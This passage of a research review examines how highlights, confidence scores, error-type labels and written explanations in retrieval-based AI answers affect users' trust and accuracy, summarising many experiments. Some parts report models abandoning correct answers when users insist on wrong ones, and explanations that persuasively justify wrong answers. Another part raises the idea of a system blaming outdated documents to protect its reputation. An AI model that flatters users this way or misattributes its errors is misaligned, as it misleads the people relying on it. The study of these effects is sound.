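The highlights made people faster and more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. Judging by the spread of scores and the group sizes, the rise in wrong answers accepted is probably real, but the rise in right answers accepted could be chance.

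Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. If the percentages are accurate, that is true only when more than about 75% of the answers are right. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the highlights would lead users to accept about five more right answers and nearly two more wrong ones. That may still be a bad trade if trusting a wrong figure could cost an employee a month's pay.

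These highlights match the answer to the question, not to a retrieved document. But the reading questions come with a passage of text, so there the highlights work much like a link to a retrieved passage. Do and colleagues found a similar effect when they numbered the sentences of the source or highlighted the relevant ones. Trust went up, but participants said it became harder to judge whether the answer was accurate.

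An orange mark gives the reader a reason to check the answer, but a mark of support gives her a reason to stop checking, even though it can be right about a claim's source when the claim doesn't apply to her. If an interface had colored "10 weeks" in both the research associate's answer and the passage about temporary staff, it would have correctly shown where the number came from, but she would have had less reason to read on to the sentence that excluded her.

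Marks that show information is supported aren't always harmful. In the shopping task, people who saw both green and red marks did at least as well as those who saw only red. The colors in that task mostly separated right figures from wrong ones, whereas in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, wrong answers had highlights too.

### When the score is wrong

Most of these experiments used marks that were accurate by design. The largest, in *When Should I Trust This?*, deliberately paired confidence indicators with both right and wrong answers. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some saw a wrong answer, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, marked as high confidence.

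On a 5-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the confidence indicator was high and 3.62 when it was low. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The indicator therefore affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and there was no sign that it had less influence when it was wrong. Both effects are small, and participants judged a single screenshot, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions.

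The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust dropped more sharply after a confident error, so they suggest that designers err on the side of low confidence. This advice is reasonable if users eventually learn the truth. But an employee who is told 16 weeks with high confidence and never hears of the new edition has no reason to lose trust.

Experiments on news headlines also suggest that a mostly accurate checker can do harm when it makes mistakes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the fact-checks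 wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when the fact-checks expressed uncertainty.

This second effect suggests a risk for interfaces with a middle category such as "medium support" or "can't confirm", which readers may take as mild approval. But judging headlines differs from judging handbook answers, because people bring political loyalties to headlines and the participants had no document in which to look up the answer. A wrong label may do less damage if it links to a short passage and the reader opens the link.

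Wrong marks also waste users' attention. In a system that seldom errs, most of a good detector's flags can be false, and an employee who has checked several and found no errors may reasonably start to ignore the rest.

### What readers make of unmarked text

When an interface marks some sentences as doubtful, readers may assume that the others are sound. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. In their experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made those headlines less believable, but people who saw the warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a further experiment with 1,568 people, the effect also influenced which headlines people chose to share. It disappeared when the researchers put "verified" labels on some true headlines, because readers then no longer had reason to think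 that an unlabeled headline had passed a check.

Users of U-Lens described the same habit. One told Mei and colleagues that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted not reading the unmarked text carefully. But one participant spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed. These comments come from interviews, and nobody measured how many unmarked errors people overlooked.

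Assuming that unflagged text is accurate is more reasonable for a retrieval-augmented answer than for news. Fact-checkers look at only a few stories, so a missing label is weak evidence that a headline is true, whereas a detector can examine every sentence of an answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues' figures for their claim checker show how far a missing flag can be trusted. They compared its verdicts with human annotations on 6,921 claims from answers that another detector had already flagged as faulty.

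| | Claims | Unsupported, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 2,584 | 1,035 (40%) |
| Not flagged | 4,337 | 171 (4%) |
| All | 6,921 | 1,206 (17%) |

Readers are right to trust an unflagged claim more than an average one, because its chance of being unsupported is 4% rather than 17%. But one in seven unsupported claims is unflagged, and some readers will never check the unflagged text. The detector that first picked out the faulty answers also missed some. Of the 1,784 answers it passed, 203 (11%) contained a hallucination. An interface built on both programs would show all 203 without any marks.

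A sentence can also be unmarked because it was never checked, as with the sentences that Google's grounding check skips. If supported sentences are unmarked too, the reader can't tell them apart. Marking every sentence would solve this, as the "verified" labels did for headlines, but it would also add the kind of support marks that made students accept wrong answers. A reasonable compromise is to reserve a strong color for doubtful sentences, give supported sentences a plain link to their source passage, and label unchecked sentences as unchecked.

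### Rewriting or removing the claim

The system could deal with doubtful claims before readers see them, so readers wouldn't have to judge them. Participants in Do and Geyer's experiment judged statements well when the false parts were gone, and they trusted the system more. They also didn't rate the shortened answers as significantly less complete, perhaps because they knew too little about the subjects to notice what was missing.

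Mulakkayala and colleagues tested automatic repairs that rely on an imperfect checker. They took 916 answers that a detector had flagged, split them into 7,926 claims and compared three ways of repairing the claims that failed the check. The first deletes the claim, the second tries to replace it with the closest text from the source, and the third has a language model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite fails a second check, the system tries a simpler repair, and it deletes the claim if no other repair passes.

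In their example about the arrested woman, deletion removes the supported prison term along with the unsupported date. Rewriting removes only the date, giving "She could face 15 years in prison".

| | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims left in the answers | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Answers that Llama 3.1 70B still judged to contain a hallucination (91% before repair) | 65% | 69% | 71% |

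Deletion removes the most hallucinations and the most information. All three language models used as judges gave the methods the same ranking, but their estimates of the amounts varied widely, and they wrongly flagged hallucinations in most of the answers that human annotators had marked as having none. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Nobody asked readers which version they found most useful.

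A repair can also look better than it is when judged by how much text is left. In one case, the system replaced an unsupported remark about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its confusing menu. The new sentence is faithful to the source but unrelated to the remark it replaced.

False flags are the bigger problem. Annotators had no objection to 60% of the flagged claims that the researchers could compare with the human annotations, so deleting them all would remove more sound claims than unsupported ones. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean, and deletion left those clean answers with about three quarters of their text on average.

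A false flag does less damage when the system highlights the text than when it deletes it. If the interface highlights "16 weeks" by mistake, the employee can open the handbook and see that the number is right. If the system deletes it, she may conclude that the handbook doesn't cover parental leave. If the system changes it to "several weeks", the answer is still true, but she can't use it to plan her return to work.

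Removing text does less harm if the reader can undo it. Do and Geyer showed "[..]" wherever they had cut text, because most people they consulted about the design wanted to know that text was missing. They also suggest letting users hover over the marker to see the hidden words.

A company could also set a higher bar for deleting a claim than for highlighting it, but that wouldn't make deletion reliable with the checker that Mulakkayala and colleagues used. At the strictest setting they tested, it flagged only claims it gave less than a 10% chance of being supported, and 54% of those flags were still false. A checker like that can suggest which claims to verify, but it isn't accurate enough to decide which ones to delete.

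## Does it help to say what kind of error is suspected?

A highlight shows the employee which sentence to doubt, but not what to do about it. A participant in the U-Lens experiment by Mei and colleagues complained about plain confidence labels: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" The argument for an interface that also names the suspected fault is that different faults have different remedies.

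| Suspected fault | What would probably help | What would probably waste her time |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the right page | Searching again in other words, or browsing the handbook's contents | Rereading the rules on sick leave |
| The model misread the passage | Reading the passage | Searching again, since the right passage is already there |
| The handbook is out of date | Asking personnel, or finding the new edition | Reading the passage, which agrees with the answer |

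Muthyam makes a similar argument for developers, who need to know whether to work on the retriever or the generator.

A user who knows the kind of error can go straight to the right remedy, while one who sees only a general warning that "this may be wrong" has to guess. This assumes that the remedies differ, the system can identify the error, the user understands the label, and she acts on it. A wrong label could be worse than a general warning because it would send her to the wrong remedy.

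She could also open the cited passage, which would expose the first two faults in the table but not the third. For a reader who always does that, a label adds little except when the third fault is suspected. But most people don't open sources, so a label could help them if it gave them a specific reason to.

### Do the remedies differ?

The clearest evidence that naming the suspected kind of error helps comes from tests on models, not human users. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that models had given from memory. They put each answer back into the conversation as an earlier guess, then tried different ways of helping the model correct it. The questions were hard, each requiring several facts from a collection of about 100,000 documents.

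- Returning 20 results per search instead of five found more of the documents that contained the answer (a rise of 8.6 percentage points), but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0.
- Placing a page with the answer at the top of the first search results often failed because the model never opened it.
- Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a passage that didn't settle the question. Even so, Nemotron used up its searches without giving an answer in 19 of 51 runs.

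The right fix depended on which step had failed, and searching more widely did little when the model wasn't reading what it found. The biggest gain came from pasting the decisive passage into the prompt, which doesn't help our employee, because if she had that passage she could read the answer herself. The results suggest that she should open the listed pages, since the model may not have.

Pagadala and colleagues also tested what happens when a user claims to be certain of the wrong answer and asks the model to confirm it, which users probably do quite often. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and that of gpt-oss by 12.6, even though the passages they were given contained the right answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points when the model itself had given a confident answer earlier. It is probably better to recheck a doubtful answer in a new conversation than to argue about it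 in the old one. This applies whatever the fault is, so the user doesn't need to diagnose it first.

Sometimes the problem is an ambiguous question. An employee who asks "How much leave do I get?" could mean parental leave or annual leave, and neither a new search nor a careful reading will settle which. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that sorts uncertain questions into ambiguous ones, ones where the model lacks knowledge, and ones with both problems. Clarifying the question reduced the model's uncertainty most for questions the method classed as ambiguous and least for those it attributed to missing knowledge, as one would expect if the two problems need different remedies.

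### Can the system identify the fault?

This premise is weaker. Leung and colleagues' classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage at which the error occurred in 57.8% of cases, even with the right answer available. A simpler label might be accurate enough, since a user only needs to know whether to search again or read the passage.

Leung and colleagues' counts suggest that naming the kind of error helps little more than always advising users to search again. If their four stages are grouped into "before generation" and "generation", the classifier chose the right group for 286 of the 377 errors that they checked by hand (76%). Advice to search again every time would have been right for 284 (75%), because most errors in that pipeline arose before generation. The label would be more useful in a system with a more even mix of faults, but a live system would probably classify errors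 less accurately.

Developers' categories also fit users' needs badly. Leung and colleagues call it a generation error when the model makes up an answer that no passage contains. This is reasonable for a developer, who can change the model's instructions. But an employee who saw "generation error" and followed the table above would reread the rules on sick leave. "The search found nothing about parental leave" would be a much more useful label for the same fault.

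Asking the model what it is unsure about is a poor way to identify the kind of error to suspect. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that current models are bad at judging the source of their own uncertainty. They tend to attribute it to an ambiguous question and seldom to their own inability to answer. An interface that relied on their judgment would often ask users to rephrase questions that were already clear.

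A system can identify how a claim relates to the retrieved passages more reliably than it can identify which stage failed. The detector in Kamei and colleagues' experiment separated contradicting claims from unsupported ones almost perfectly on its test material. This kind of label doesn't show users where the error arose, but researchers have at least tested it on people.

### Two colors instead of one

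Kamei and colleagues had 12 annotators read answers about the fictional company's documents. Of the 100 answers that the researchers prepared, 63 contained a planted contradiction, a planted unsupported claim or both. For the main experiment, each annotator worked through 80 answers, 20 with each of four interfaces:

1. no marks
2. one color for every sentence that the detector flagged
3. two colors, one for contradicting claims and one for unsupported claims
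4. the same two colors, with a short explanation of each flag and a quotation from the documents

Each answer came with three multiple-choice questions about the company, which tested whether people came away with the right information. Annotators had five minutes and could click a button to open the documents. They saw the interfaces in different orders, and the experiment produced 960 trials and 2,880 quiz answers.

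| | No marks | One color | Two colors | Two colors and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions answered correctly | 78.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| Questions about contradicting claims | 70.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Questions about unsupported claims | 72.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Questions about sound claims | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Document views per 20 answers | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
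| Average time, if within the limit | 153 seconds | 153 seconds | 162 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Trials that ran out of time | 9.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

Marks in a single color reduced the share of wrong quiz answers from 21.9% to 15.6%, and nearly all of the improvement was on questions about faulty claims.

Adding a second color, so that the interface starts to show what kind of error is suspected, made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.17). The estimated odds of a right answer were 1.34 times as high with two colors as with one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 2.01, so the second color could have slightly lowered the odds or about doubled them. Adding explanations to the two colors produced no measurable gain.

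The evidence that two colors slowed annotators was clearer than the evidence that they helped. When annotators finished within the time limit, they took about 11% longer with two colors than with one, by the researchers' statistical estimate (the raw averages differ by 5%). They may have needed the extra time to work out what each color meant. The share of trials that ran out of time didn't differ clearly.

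People opened the documents most often with two colors and least often with explanations. Knowing the type of error may have given people something to look for, and the explanations may have saved them from looking. Some annotators did write that the explanations let them answer at once or served as excerpts of the evidence. But the evidence for a difference in document views was weak (p = 0.06) and depended on which statistical model the researchers used. The clicks also don't show whether anyone read the documents.

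After the experiment, the annotators ranked the richer of the four interfaces as more useful, with the one that gave explanations at the top. This trend was statistically strong, unlike the differences in their ratings of trust and workload during the task. Choosing an interface by these users' preferences would have favored explanations, even though they scored no higher with them than with two colors alone.

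This was a hard test of whether naming the type of error helps, because opening the documents worked for both types. The documents always determined the correct quiz answers, so nobody needed to search again or look for a newer edition. The second color could help only by showing people what to expect when they looked. In the table, it raised accuracy by 5.0 points on contradicting claims and 1.2 points on unsupported ones. The gain may be larger for contradicting claims because people can find the correct version in the document, which they can't do for unsupported claims. However, Kamei and colleagues present these figures only descriptively, so the difference may be due to chance.

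### When the label is wrong

After the main experiment, the same 12 people read 20 more answers with the two-color interface. Kamei and colleagues had flipped the detector's labels on 10 of these answers. Participants answered 78.6% of the quiz questions correctly for those 10 and 90.0% for the other 10 (p = 0.04). Although they knew the labels were imperfect, there was no clear evidence that they opened the documents more often when the labels were wrong.

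The 78.6% is almost the same as the score without any marks in the main experiment. If the two scores can be compared, wrong labels cancelled the benefit of highlighting but did little further harm. However, the answers were different, and the annotators had already worked through 80 others, so they may have been more tired or more practiced.

The difference between the two sets of 10 is also uncertain, because the answers with flipped labels may have been harder. A better test would show the same answer with correct labels to some people and wrong labels to others. Still, wrong labels very likely do some harm to people who follow correct ones.

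### Notes on what an answer lacks

An interface can also describe a weakness in words. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asked which one they trusted more. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant passages that covered the topic well. The worse one came from the model's memory or from passages that covered only one aspect. After choosing, participants saw the same two answers again with truthful notes and chose once more. There were three kinds of note, each tested on 10 questions of its own:

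- **Sourcing.** The better answer came with a list of its supporting passages. The note on the worse one began, "The response has no traceable origin".
- **Grounding.** The better answer had a link from each statement to its source, and the note on the worse one warned that readers couldn't reliably check its claims.
- **Missing aspects.** The note on the better answer said that it covered several aspects of the topic. The note on the worse one warned that it covered only one and listed what it might have left out.

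Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes (28%) and in 165 with them (55%). They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 69 comparisons, of which 27 had grounding notes, 23 had sourcing notes and 19 had notes on missing aspects. These counts don't show which kind of note works best, because each kind came with different questions.

The improvement is large, but participants could have picked the better answer from the notes alone, without reading either answer. Because all the notes were truthful, the results don't show which participants used them to judge the answers and which simply did as the notes implied. Telling them apart would require some pairs with misleading notes. Participants also always saw the version without notes first, so some may have changed their minds because they read the answers twice, or because being asked the same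 question again with a new note looked like a hint.

Perhaps more surprisingly, participants failed to prefer the better answer, meaning the better sourced or more complete one, in 135 comparisons even with the notes. Their comments suggest that many had reasons. Some found the worse answer clearer or more practical, and some didn't care about sources for a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel movie is best. An answer from memory may well have been accurate too, so choosing an answer despite a note about its sources isn't always a mistake.

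The 300 comparisons also came from only 21 participants, and the six who completed every task supplied 180 of the comparisons.

In a real product, the notes would sometimes be wrong, and notes about missing information are probably the hardest to get right. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a language model looked for planted errors in written reasoning. It caught more than 75% of contradictions and hallucinations under every wording of its instructions, but its detection rate for omissions ranged from 31% to 90% depending on the wording. The model does much better when its instructions mention omissions, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to find. A company therefore has to anticipate omissions before it can warn users about them.

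An earlier experiment, reported in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024), did include flawed notes. Each of 160 crowd workers rated short answers to 10 questions. Some answers were accurate, and others were wrong, one-sided or incomplete. Most workers also saw the source passage, a confidence score and, where it applied, a note on the answer's limitations. For half of those workers, all of this added information was flawed. The source was on the right topic but didn't support the answer, the confidence score was low for good answers and high for bad ones, and the note described an irrelevant limitation. For example, an answer on a controversial topic might carry a warning that the question was ambiguous.

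Workers gave lower usefulness ratings when the extra information was flawed, and they also rated the confidence scores lower. But their ratings of how well the assistant helped them see its limitations didn't differ significantly between accurate and flawed notes, even though the researchers had meant the flawed ones to be easy to spot. In written comments, some workers praised flawed notes, and nobody mentioned that the sources didn't match the answers.

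This casts doubt on the premise that users understand a label, because someone who understood "the question is ambiguous" should notice when the question plainly isn't. The comparison is rough, though. Workers rated the limitation notes once, at the end of the session, and those who saw good answers with accurate information had no notes to rate because there were no limitations to report. Nobody had to use an answer for anything, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong note would have led people to the wrong remedy.

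Workers gave the highest usefulness ratings to answers with no extra information, whether the answers were good or bad. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that the extra information either cluttered the answers or made people more critical of them. Making people more critical of bad answers would be a success, but the ratings can't show which happened.

### Do people act on a specific warning?

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) compared specific warnings with no warning on tasks that didn't involve retrieval. The study asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's suggestions. A third group saw the suggestions plus a warning on the 10 of 30 items where the AI was weak, for instance that it often confuses two kinds of woodpecker.

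People who got suggestions with warnings were more accurate on the review and bird tasks than people who worked alone. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall than people who got suggestions without warnings, which is the comparison that tests whether warnings help. There were no overall differences on the satellite task.

The woodpeckers are the exception. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on them than people who worked alone, and adding the warning removed that gap. In the fake-review task, the warnings did not significantly change how well people judged the reviews that carried them, even though the AI was wrong about four in five reviews with many exclamation marks. Always reversing the AI's verdict on those reviews would have been right four times in five, because each review was either genuine or fake.

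Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings failed on hotel reviews because people didn't know how to act on them. A person can look again at a woodpecker's head but can't easily check whether a reviewer really stayed in a hotel. If they are right, the label "the model may have misread this passage" should be useful, because an employee can read the passage. "The handbook may be out of date" would be less useful unless the interface also showed whom to ask.

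The wording may matter too. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed people a simulated household robot that had got stuck. Some explanations named only the failed step ("Robot could not find the object"), and others also gave the cause (the object was hidden from view). The 70 participants included in the results then had to identify the cause and suggest a remedy.

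Unsurprisingly, people improved more at identifying the cause when the explanation included it. They also chose the remedy clearly better than people who got no explanation, but not clearly better than people who were told only which step had failed. "Retrieval failed" is like naming only the failed step, while "the search found only the rules on sick leave" is like including the cause. The robot experiment modestly supports including the cause, mainly because it helps people understand what went wrong.

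Even a clear suggestion leaves the decision to the user. People using U-Lens followed its main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks, and some of those who did something else had good reasons. One avoided asking the same model again because its reply might support its first answer, a sensible worry given what Pagadala and colleagues found. Ten of the 18 participants said the advice helped them word a question or know what to look for on a page.

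Some users won't check an answer however it is labelled. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports on 21 participants who received information about a model's uncertainty and still didn't verify its answers. Some of them said they trusted the AI. A more specific label might persuade a few of these people to check, but it doesn't address that trust.

Naming the fault might also protect the system's reputation more than it helps the user. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot made navigation errors, and blaming external factors restored trust most effectively. A company might therefore be tempted to blame an outdated document when its model had misread a current one. An employee who believed this would keep trusting the model and look for a new edition when she only needed to read the passage.

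### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the labels the original argument is about. Kamei and colleagues varied how claims related to documents that were always sufficient, and Łajewska and Balog compared truthful notes with no notes. Łajewska and colleagues left out cases where the search had failed, reasoning that the system should then report that it found no answer.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that randomly showed some users a "retrieval failed" label and others a "generation failed" label, although one may exist in journals they didn't cover. None of the 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues appears to have done so either. The closest experiment, by Kaate and colleagues, used an AI-generated customer profile that made up a response to a question its data couldn't answer. Blanchard and colleagues count explicit statements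 that no source data exist among the cues that have changed users' behavior, so a label such as "the search found nothing on this" may help. Some tools, such as *RAGTrace* (2025), instead show users the whole pipeline, but the 11 people who tried *RAGTrace* all had experience with language models.

A direct test would need answers with faults in retrieval, generation or the corpus. It would also need sound answers, to show whether the labels make people reject those too. Participants could search again, read the passage or consult another source, but would have time for only one or two of these. One group would see "this may be wrong", a second would see a label naming the actual kind of fault, and a third would see a label that was wrong about as often as a real detector's. The researchers would record what each person did first and whether they ended up with the right answer. If the second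 group did better than the first but the third didn't, naming the fault would be worthwhile only once detectors could diagnose faults more accurately.

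## How do written explanations change users' reasoning?

A language model can write a paragraph about its answer as easily as a one-line label such as "the search found only the rules on sick leave", and most chatbots write the paragraph by default. The paragraph can give reasons the answer is right, give reasons it may be wrong, or describe how the system produced it. The table shows what each might look like for the research associate who was entitled to 16 weeks of parental leave but got the answer "10 weeks".

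| Explanation | What she might read | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the answer is right | "Research assistants are temporary staff, and temporary staff get 10 weeks." | She notices that she isn't an assistant | It sounds conclusive, so she doesn't open the handbook |
| Why it may be wrong | "The rule for temporary staff doesn't cover research associates." | She learns of the exception that the model overlooked | A model can write an equally convincing objection to a correct answer |
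| How the system produced it | "The system looked up your contract type, found a passage on research assistants, and then searched for the leave of temporary staff." | She sees where the search went astray | The account may not match what the system did |

### Reasons for the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, "Theta". Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, and others added a paragraph of reasons, three links, or both. The researchers had ChatGPT write reasons supporting Theta's answer, even when it was wrong. The links led to real, relevant pages, most of them accurate.

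| | Answer only | With reasons | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Written explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Without links, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%, which on its own could be chance. But explanations had the same effect when links were present, and the combined rise, from about 73% to 80%, is probably not chance. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

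People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

The participants' ratings show why giving reasons is risky. On a 7-point scale, adding reasons raised the rated quality of the justification from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found the case for a wrong answer just as good. Reasons also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65.3% to 27.6%. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while sources make it easier to check.

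Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a link under a wrong answer, 37.0% of them ended up with the right answer, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Participants chose when to click, so the links may not account for all of that difference. The result is also modest, given that the linked pages mostly held the correct information.

A company that already shows links might still gain by adding reasons. In this experiment, adding them to links raised users' acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points, so it would increase the number of correct decisions if more than about 57% of the answers were right. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, users would make about 74 correct decisions with links and reasons and 69 with links alone, though they would accept more of the wrong answers. The real figures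 would differ because everyday questions are less misleading than the ones tested.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote from retrieved passages. Eighty crowd workers each judged 20 claims that people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. The model's own verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The model is now old, and each version in the table had only 16 participants.

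| What people saw | Correct judgments when the model's verdict was right | Correct judgments when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against, without a separate verdict | 73% | 56% |

People who read the explanation were almost exactly as accurate overall as people who read the passages (74% and 73%), and they took about 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, people who relied on it did worse than chance. They often said that it had looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject.

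Showing the passages next to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, longer than with either alone, and when the model was wrong they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for passages alone. With groups this small, that difference could be chance. One possible reason for it is that people read the model's conclusion before the evidence.

### Contradictions that give an error away

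A written explanation gives the reader more material to check, and sometimes it contradicts itself. For example, one of Theta's replies said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the numbers could see that Brazil has only about half.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions, because the contradictions arose by chance on three of them and the researchers didn't add or remove any.

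Contradictions also helped people in the experiment by Si and colleagues. People who saw only an explanation sometimes judged the claim correctly even though the explanation was wrong, and a contradiction was the reason in 40.7% of these cases. One claim, which was true, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model labelled it false, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx, New York.

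Contradictions in an explanation can help readers notice that an answer is wrong, but this benefit is unreliable because a stronger model will probably contradict itself less often, even when it is wrong. An explanation based on last year's handbook, for example, would be outdated but consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest having a program find and highlight contradictions, which would at least help readers who now overlook them.

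### Arguments against the answer

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in 9 of them. Participants then repeated the tasks with a list of suggested follow-ups, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation, sources, or reasons the answer might be wrong.

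After the follow-ups, people kept their original answer in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. The sample is small, and people chose their own follow-ups, so these results don't show what a request for objections would do by itself.

Si and colleagues tested objections by showing people the model's arguments for and against a claim side by side. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Some of the effect may come from hiding the model's verdict rather than from the opposing arguments, since people who saw both sides had no single conclusion to copy.

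The drop occurred partly because the model argued well for false claims. One such claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. The model correctly placed him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, the model repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. A reader couldn't tell from the two paragraphs which was right. People said they chose the more convincing side in 41.8% of cases. In another 26.9%, the model failed to argue for one side, so both paragraphs reached the same conclusion, which was a useful clue.

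Reading the passages worked at least as well as reading both arguments. An objection is therefore probably most useful when it quotes the source (for example, the sentence that excludes research associates), because the reader can then check the quotation instead of judging a debate.

Wording explanations to match the model's internal confidence may also help. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which this brought users' confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy.

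### Accounts of how the system reached the answer

Readers easily mistake the reasons a system gives for an answer for an account of how it produced that answer. In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat faithful descriptions of how it had reached its answers. Some participants with technical knowledge strongly disagreed, including one who said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

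That objection is sound, because a model can justify an answer without knowing where it came from. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) generated some of the explanations in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* this way. BERT, a much smaller and older model than today's chatbots, picked answers out of short texts. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the text, the question and BERT's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, without giving it any information about how BERT had chosen that answer.

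They also tested saliency maps, which highlight the words that contributed most to a model's output. These maps can mislead even though they come from the model's own calculations. When asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death, BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and one map highlighted the words "posthumously declared" beside that phrase. The right answer, Khagan, was earlier in the same sentence. A reader could easily take the highlighted words as proof that BERT had parsed the sentence correctly.

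In the main experiment, 136 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with the source text in view. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly between types of explanation, and some groups that saw no explanation did better than groups that saw ChatGPT's explanations or the more popular maps. People who trusted the AI more and liked its explanations more tended to perform worse.

Distrust was bound to help when half the answers were wrong, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge, and some groups had only about 15 people. The experiment is better evidence against choosing explanations by how much users like them, because the least popular type of map was associated with the highest accuracy.

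Sometimes the best explanation is the relevant sentence from the text. When the researchers asked another 40 people to explain their own answers, 60 of the 82 written explanations copied or paraphrased the text. Participants in the main experiment trusted such extracts more than ChatGPT's explanations. But quotations don't always lead to better judgments. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, adding explanations with quotations to two-color highlights brought no measurable gain.

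### Why one experiment found a benefit

*Fact or Fiction?* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 97 people and a retrieval-augmented system. People detected made-up content better with factual and analogical explanations than with no explanation, but they needed more time and mental effort. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasons increase overreliance, but the two results can be reconciled in several ways.

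Almost any relevant explanation can do better than no explanation at all. The explanations that Si and colleagues tested raised accuracy from 59% to 74% compared with showing the claim alone, even though they did harm when they were wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, reasons without links raised the overall share of correct decisions from 44.5% to 47.7% but also led people to accept more wrong answers. Overall accuracy can therefore improve even when overreliance increases.

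The word "explanation" may also mean different things. In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues describe a 2026 prototype whose factual explanations are references to source documents and whose analogical explanations are similar cases from the knowledge base. If the earlier experiment used these terms the same way, its factual explanations were more like Theta's links than Theta's reasons.

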